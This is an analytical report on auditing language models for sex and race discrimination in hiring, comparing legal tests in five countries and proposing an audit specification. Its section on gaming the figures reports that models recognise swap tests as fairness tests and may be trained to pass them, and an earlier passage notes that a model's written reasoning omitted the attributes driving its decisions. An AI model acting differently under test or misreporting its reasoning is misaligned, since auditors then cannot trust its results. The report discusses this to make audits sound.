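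In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the company had reorganised its Model Spec around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that one of these, care, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. A new subsection covers how past conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Memory could make accommodation easier. For example, an assistant that remembers a user is blind can recommend a bank that does not require a selfie. But memory could also do harm if the assistant remembers that a user is a mother and starts suggesting part-time jobs.

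In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give no guidance on difficult cases. The older example of Mike and Maria has the same weakness, because hardly anyone thinks a name affects a proof. A more useful example would involve two equally good candidates, one of whom spent two years at home with a baby.

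### Whether one reply can discriminate

Courts developed the test for indirect discrimination for rules and practices, such as a promotion exam or a pay scale, and a single chat reply does not look like either. In *Ishola v Transport for London* (2020), the Court of Appeal in London held that a one-off decision is not necessarily a practice, because there has to be some sign that the employer would treat a similar case the same way. A model's reply will often meet that condition, since the same model answers millions of people and tends to respond to similar messages in similar ways.

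Anthropic makes much the same point when it asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message. It explains that Claude's choices about how to reply are "more like policies than individual choices". Anthropic uses this exercise mainly to judge the risk of misuse, for example when somebody asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. The exercise would work equally well for identifying which groups a standard answer would fail.

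One reply can sometimes prove direct discrimination, for instance if the model advises a manager to reject a candidate because she is pregnant. A single pair of replies usually proves much less, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose a model gives a student's proof a mark of 5 in 90% of runs and 4.5 in the other 10%, whatever the student's name. A single comparison will then give Maria a lower mark than Mike 9% of the time, although the model is not biased. If the model gives Maria the lower mark in 15% of runs and Mike in 10%, it is biased, but an auditor will usually miss the bias with 100 runs of each version and usually detect it with 1,000.

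An audit of many replies can also reveal a pattern even when each reply looks sensible. Suppose parents ask an assistant how to get back to work after two years at home, and it suggests part-time jobs to 400 of 1,000 mothers and 150 of 1,000 fathers. Few of the mothers would object to their own reply, but together the replies steer women towards part-time work, much as Facebook's algorithm steered them towards receptionist jobs.

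If the auditor wrote the messages and changed only "mother" to "father", the gap would be strong evidence of direct discrimination. If real users wrote them, part of the gap may come from what they asked. Mothers might mention school hours more often, and an assistant that suggests part-time work to everyone who mentions school hours would pass the swap test. Adjusting for school hours would make the gap disappear, but it could also hide part of the women's disadvantage, like adjusting for direct payment at the South African medical schemes. The auditor therefore needs a sample of real conversations as well as invented ones. The real conversations are private and often do not reveal the user's sex, so the developer would probably have to count the results and give the auditor totals.

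Equal figures across groups are not always the right target. An auditor could follow Wang and colleagues' design by writing some pairs of messages that should get different replies and others that should get the same reply, and recording the reason for each. A blind user who asks how to open a bank account needs different advice from a sighted one, but both should get the same answer about the interest rate. The auditor should separately score the pairs that depend on a contested value, so that a developer who rejects that value can still use the rest.

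Some of the pairs should differ only in the user's country. If a university asks whether it may reserve a post for a woman, the answer may be yes in the Netherlands but is usually no in Britain. An assistant that does not know where the university is should ask or explain that the answer varies by country, and an auditor can count how often it does either.

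## One hiring model audited under every test

Most published audits of language models that assess CVs are swap tests on invented applications, which need no data about real applicants. Some audits find a preference for women or Black applicants, others find the reverse, and one of the most recent finds no reliable preference.

### Why the audits disagree

The age of the model is part of the explanation. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models on yes-or-no decisions about whether to give an applicant a phone interview. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of applications for American entry-level jobs, identical except for a white-sounding or Black-sounding name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, approved applicants with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white-sounding names, and nine favoured Black-sounding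 ones, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models that completed the test for sex favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

Only the pairs that get different answers carry information about a preference. GPT-3.5 Turbo split 1,396 pairs, 953 in favour of the white name (b) and 443 in favour of the Black one (c). McNemar's test combines the two counts:

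(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

By chance, the result would exceed 3.84 only about one time in 20.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also found slight preferences for women and non-white candidates. They suspect the cause is the later training developers use to correct bias. But a model's age can't explain everything, because two audits disagree about the same model. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) summarises an experiment in which five models scored about 361,000 invented CVs out of 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which favoured men in the yes-or-no test, scored women 0.45 points higher than men. It scored Black men 0.30 points lower than white men, enough to reduce their chance of passing an 80-point cut-off by 1.4 percentage points.

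The result of an audit can therefore depend on what researchers ask the model to produce. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire women but recommended lower pay for them. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions. All five gave the male version a higher salary on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%, whether playing a recruiter or a senior personnel expert. But the versions also differed in wording, with women described as "understanding" and men as "technical". When the researchers held the wording constant for 300 CVs and four models, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in four of the eight combinations of model and role.

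An average can also hide opposite preferences. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes an experiment with 35,280 CVs for 98 occupations, in which the average gender gap was close to zero. Carlos Carrasco Farré, a business school professor quoted in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), says that models marked women down in male-dominated occupations and men down in female-dominated ones. In occupations where women held fewer than 10% of the jobs, a female candidate was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening. Telling the models to be neutral barely helped, and telling them to favour women overcorrected by more than 20% of the score.

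The same thing happens with real applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications screened by pymetrics, a company whose models score people on computer games rather than CVs. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the American four-fifths rule. But when each position was tested separately, 10.6% of those with enough data failed the rule by a statistically significant margin. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions that failed. Only 40% of applicants had stated their race, so the true figures could differ.

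Realistic instructions can bring out a preference that a simple test misses. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found little bias when they gave models a CV and a warning not to discriminate. When they added details such as a company's culture page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. In the 63 CVs they examined on which one model's decision changed with the candidate's race or sex, the model's written reasoning never mentioned either.

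Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The advantage a candidate got from being listed first was about as large as the largest difference between groups. When four candidates differed only in name, the models ranked them equal every time, and usually identified the request as a fairness test when asked afterwards. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on comparisons that disguised the test by varying the candidates' quality. Their result is stronger evidence against large gaps than against small ones, and it applies only to the prompts they used.

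An employer can't rely on any of these results for its own model. It has to test the version it uses, with its own instructions and vacancies.

### An invented audit

Suppose a city's transport agency, which as a public body is subject to constitutional rules as well as employment statutes, uses a language model to shortlist depot supervisors. The agency told the model to look for a stable work history, and the model marks down any career break of a year or more. In Onrec's *AI CV screening risks keeping women out of the workplace* (2026), the technology executive Sheila Flavell warns that screening tools may disadvantage women returning to work, though she gives no measurements.

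| | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| No career break | 165 of 700 (24%) | 235 of 900 (26%) |
| Career break | 15 of 300 (5%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| All applicants | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 240 of 1,000 (24%) |
| All applicants, scored on total relevant experience | 210 of 1,000 (21%) | 230 of 1,000 (23%) |

The model shortlists women at 75% of the rate of men, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 89%. Chance would produce a gap this large about one time in a thousand.

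The auditor then runs each of the 2,000 applications twice, once with a woman's name and once with a man's. The decision changes for 20 of them (1%), and each of those 20 makes the shortlist only with the woman's name. Rerunning an unchanged application always gives the same decision, so the model does favor women's names, although nobody at the agency chose this.

Suppose ten of those 20 applications came from women and ten from men. If everyone had a man's name, the model would shortlist 170 women and 240 men. The preference therefore hides part of the gap by reducing it from seven points to six.

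Finally, the auditor replaces the preference for unbroken employment with a score for total relevant experience. The gap between men and women falls from 60 people to 20, or two percentage points. The remaining gap could be chance, but the women's shortlisting rate could also still be as low as 77% of the men's. Blind work samples suggest that 70% of the new shortlist could do the job well, compared with 71% of the old one.

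The name swap missed the main problem because it left the career break in place. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) proposes also changing whatever a person's sex is likely to have affected. In its example, a bank rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000. Alvarez and Ruggieri compare her with men who earn about 50,796, their estimate of what she would earn as a man. An auditor of the agency could compare a mother who took two years off with a man who worked throughout. The result depends on a model of how sex affects careers, and Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that there is no single correct one. The comparison is useful for finding criteria to investigate, but a court might not accept it as proof.

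### Five legal tests side by side

| | Canada | United Kingdom | European Union | South Africa | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rule distinguishes on a protected ground, in its wording or effect | An employer applies a "provision, criterion or practice" to everyone | A practice looks neutral but disadvantages a group | A rule differentiates on a listed ground, or one that could impair dignity | A neutral rule affects one group more, or someone refuses reasonable accommodation |
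| Comparison | Flexible, with no need to name a comparator group | Between groups, among everyone the rule affects | The court chooses comparators case by case | Between groups, taking account of their position in society | As in Canada; accommodation needs no group comparison |
| Harm required | The rule reinforces, perpetuates or exacerbates disadvantage | Particular disadvantage to the group and the claimant | Particular disadvantage, which need not be serious | Unfair impact on people's interests or dignity | As in Canada; for accommodation, excluding one person is enough |
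| Evidence | Statistics, testimony, research or inference | Often statistics, with no need to explain the cause | Statistics, experiments or the company's own conduct | Statistics and testimony, with no need to prove intent | Statistics, records or one person's experience |
| Burden | The claimant proves both steps, then the other side justifies the rule | The claimant shows the disadvantage, then the employer justifies the rule | The claimant raises a presumption, then the other side rebuts it or justifies the rule | After an initial case, the respondent disproves discrimination or, on a listed ground, proves fairness | The claimant shows the impact or exclusion, then the other side answers |
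| Justification | *Oakes* for governments; undue hardship for employers | Proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim | Appropriate and necessary means of achieving a legitimate aim | Fairness, including whether criteria are intrinsic to the activity | Less settled for neutral rules; undue burden for accommodation |
| Remedial measures | Need a genuine aim of helping a disadvantaged group | Preference only between equally qualified candidates | Tie-break with an individual assessment | Must meet the three *Van Heerden* conditions | States may reserve posts, with data on representation |

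### The career-break criterion under each test

The agency's preference for unbroken employment would probably fail in all five places, but a rejected woman would have to prove different things.

In Canada, the shortlist figures and the number of women with career breaks would probably satisfy the first step. She would then need more than the six-point gap to show that the criterion reinforces women's disadvantage, such as research on who takes unpaid leave and how it affects later pay.

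In Britain, under *Essop*, she could rely on the gap without explaining it, but would have to show that the criterion disadvantaged her too. The Home Office could not remove the unknown cause of the gap and rerun its exam, but the agency can rescore her application on total experience. If she still falls well below the cut-off, the agency can argue that the preference for unbroken employment did not cause her rejection. Many of the 285 rejected women with career breaks may be in that position, since the new version shortlists only 30 more women overall.

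EU judges have no fixed threshold, but the gap is larger than in *Seymour-Smith*, where women met the rule at 89% of the men's rate and the court doubted that the difference was large enough. The agency might try to compare only people with the same work history. The rates are then 5% for both sexes among those who took time off, and 24% and 26% among those who did not. But this comparison would hold constant the criterion being challenged. A father who took two years off had the same 5% chance as a mother, and *CHEZ* suggests that he could also bring a claim over the disadvantage they share. British legislation has contained a similar rule since 2024.

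In South Africa, sex is a listed ground, so the agency would have to show that its criterion is fair. It would struggle to argue that continuous employment is intrinsic to supervising a depot when total experience predicts good work almost as well.

An Indian court could draw on *Nitisha*, in which the army judged women on records shaped by an earlier exclusion. It would also have to consider an applicant whose break was for treatment of a disabling illness. The audit by sex does not show how the model treats him, and there may be only three applicants like him. He does not need a statistic, because the agency owes each person a duty of accommodation, which it could meet by ignoring his break. Canadian employers have a similar duty.

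The alternative criterion is the strongest evidence against the agency in every country, because it reduces the share of suitable people so little. If it instead reduced that share from 71% to 60%, a European or British court could find the original criterion necessary, but would still have to weigh the benefit against the harm to women. A Canadian court applying *Meiorin* would look for undue hardship, which is harder for an employer to prove. The agency might have to interview more people, and it would have to show that this was a serious burden rather than an inconvenience.

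### The preference that nobody chose

The courts are less likely to agree about the preference for women's names. Under British and EU law, it looks like direct discrimination against men. Ten rejected men would have been shortlisted with a woman's name, and the agency can't defend their rejection by saying that there were only ten or that nobody intended it. The agency can't rely on the tie-break rules either, because nobody compared the men's qualifications with those of the shortlisted women.

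In Canada, a man bringing a Charter claim would have to show that the preference reinforces a disadvantage, which may be difficult when the job is supervisory. He might do better under a human rights statute, because the agency did not adopt the preference for any purpose connected with the work. In South Africa, the preference is presumptively unfair. The agency could argue that men hold a stronger position in society, although in *Walker* the court found unfair discrimination against a member of a privileged group. India's constitution permits special provision for women, but no public authority made this one, so a court might well call it arbitrary.

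Probably none of the five systems would accept the preference as a remedial measure, since nobody designed it to remedy anything. They differ mainly on whether a rejected man could win a claim. The agency should therefore remove the preference everywhere, but not before replacing the career-break criterion. Removing only the preference would leave 170 women and 240 men on the shortlist, or 180 and 250 if the agency let the ten men in.

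Hiding names may not remove the preference, because other details can reveal a person's sex. In the experiment with 98 occupations, a classifier identified the intended sex from 81% of the CVs after researchers had removed direct references to it, according to Bot Mutiny. Rather than hide details, Karvonen and Marks found the direction in a model's internal calculations that corresponds to sex or race, and shifted every application to the midpoint. This usually reduced gaps to under 1% and always to under 2.5%. The agency's preference is only 1%, so the agency would have to rerun the swap test to check whether the method had made any difference.

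### A short specification

In the table, "machine" means a program can test the item, "records" means an auditor can check it from documents and logs, and "judgement" means people have to decide and may reasonably disagree.

| No. | Applies to | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model | Changing a sign of a protected ground changes no more decisions than rerunning the same application, except under item 9 | Machine |
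| 2 | Model | Adding a career break does not lower a score unless the deployer has listed work history as a criterion | Machine |
| 3 | Model | An application's place in the list does not affect its score | Machine |
| 4 | Model | In prepared test cases, the model warns the deployer when a criterion is likely to exclude a protected group, and suggests a more direct measure | Machine |
| 5 | Deployer | Record the purpose of each criterion and the evidence that it predicts good work | Records |
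| 6 | Deployer | Show that this evidence is strong enough to justify the harm | Judgement |
| 7 | Deployer | Explain which groups are already disadvantaged and how a criterion may add to it | Judgement |
| 8 | Deployer | Count who applied and who passed each stage, by post and group, including people who did not state their group | Records |
| 9 | Deployer | Record the legal basis, size and end date of any deliberate preference, and who may depart from it | Records |
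| 10 | Deployer | Let applicants explain a break or request an adjustment, and give a named person the power to override the score | Records |
| 11 | Auditor | Report each group's counts and selection rate for each post, with the ratio and 95% intervals, before any adjustment | Records |
| 12 | Auditor | Choose subgroups in advance from research and testimony, and seek other evidence where numbers are small | Judgement |
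| 13 | Auditor | Run at least 800 swapped pairs and report changes in both directions | Machine |
| 14 | Auditor | Plant a known bias in a copy of the system and confirm that the audit detects it | Machine |
| 15 | Auditor | Remove or replace each criterion in turn, and report the gap and accuracy of each version | Machine |
| 16 | Deployer | Adopt the least harmful workable version, or explain why the loss of accuracy is too great | Judgement |
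| 17 | Auditor | Record the date, model version and instructions, and repeat the audit when any of them changes | Records |

The agency's first version fails item 1 because of the names. It passes item 2 because the agency asked for a stable work history, but the agency then needs evidence under items 5 and 6. Switching to total experience addresses the career-break problem, but the model still fails item 1.

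Item 13 specifies 800 pairs because a preference that changes 1% of decisions, always in the same direction, will then produce at least six changes about 80% of the time. By chance alone, six changes would all go in the same direction about 3% of the time. The auditor would need about 720 real applicants of each sex to detect the gap between 18% and 24% equally reliably. A smaller employer could reach that number by combining several rounds of hiring for the same post.

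The auditor reports changes in both directions because equal numbers would cancel out in a net figure. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly a million CV summaries written by four models. When the name changed, the facts stayed mostly the same, but the evaluative wording sometimes changed. In simulated hiring, this made decisions unstable without consistently favouring one group. Some instability is unrelated to names. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (2026) reports that the same recruitment algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts, so item 1 compares swaps with reruns.

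The person in item 10 needs to form their own view of an application. In an experiment at the University of Washington, 528 people showed little racial bias when they chose job candidates alone, but copied the bias of a simulated AI system when it gave them recommendations. The agency could ask reviewers to assess a sample of applications before they see the model's scores, then record how often the reviewers disagree with the model.

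### How a deployer could game the figures

The agency could raise its ratio without shortlisting any more women. If it attracted 200 more men who were unqualified, the men's rate would fall to 240 in 1,200, or 20%, and the ratio would rise from 0.75 to 0.90. Honest efforts to recruit women can lower the ratio. If 200 more women applied and the model shortlisted ten of them, the ratio would fall to 0.66. An auditor should therefore look at the counts and at how the agency recruited, rather than automatically reward a higher ratio.

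It could also shortlist more women but rank them at the bottom, where managers rarely look. Item 8 would expose this because it counts people at every later stage, including interviews and job offers.

A developer might train a model to pass familiar swap tests, which compare otherwise identical candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models easily recognise these comparisons, so the auditor should mix swapped applications into the agency's normal workload and keep the test cases secret. The auditor can also be misled by comparing different applications. When the researchers changed the wording of their instructions, Black applicants seemed to do much worse, but the two groups had been given different applications. The difference almost disappeared once the researchers compared the same applications.

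The planted bias in item 14 tests whether the audit can detect bias. If the auditor subtracts points from 5% of women's applications and the audit reports no difference, its finding that the original model is fair is very weak evidence. *AgentFairBench* (2026), another test of discrimination by language models, uses the same safeguard.

### When countries' rules conflict

A company that hires in all five places could apply the strictest rule on unequal effects everywhere, because none of them requires employers to mark down career breaks. It can't do the same with preferences, because a scoring plan that is lawful in South Africa could expose the British office to claims from men.

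The model should therefore apply no preference by default, and the deployer should set any exception under item 9 for a particular country and post. The relevant country is usually where the job is, and the company's lawyers have to decide difficult cases such as remote work. The company should not apply a South African target to an applicant for a British vacancy just because it keeps one pool of candidates.

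Under American law, timing also matters. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates did well. A US employer faces less legal risk if it searches for less harmful criteria before it uses the model on real applicants.

The software supplier may also face claims. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California allowed class-action claims against Workday to proceed over alleged discrimination by its screening software. A contract should therefore give the deployer the right to run every machine check in the specification and require the supplier to announce model changes in advance.

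### A model without its deployer's context

A shop owner might paste 12 CVs into a chat assistant and ask it to rank them for a manager's job. The assistant has no record of earlier applicants, and may not have been told which country the shop is in or what the job involves. It can't work out whether a requirement is justified. Twelve people are also too few to compare groups usefully.

The assistant can still follow items 1 to 3, which do not depend on the country or the job. Before ranking, it should list the criteria it proposes to use and let the owner correct them. If the owner wants an unbroken work history as a sign of reliability, the assistant should give the warning in item 4 and suggest references from former employers instead. It should not certify the ranking as lawful or fair.

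If the owner asks for a preference for women, the assistant can't check whether a lawful plan exists. It could ask for the details in item 9, but the owner could answer falsely. A developer could reasonably allow preferences only in products where an identifiable deployer has set them up and accepted responsibility for them. Some small employers with lawful plans would then have to apply the preference themselves.

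No single shop would detect a preference that changes 1% of decisions. The developer can test for one with invented applications, and should publish the results by occupation. It should also check whether the same people are repeatedly rejected. Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% of people who applied for ten positions through pymetrics were recommended for none of them, a higher share than independent decisions would produce. If thousands of shops use the same assistant, an applicant it misjudges may get the same result at each one, and no owner will know about the results at the other shops.
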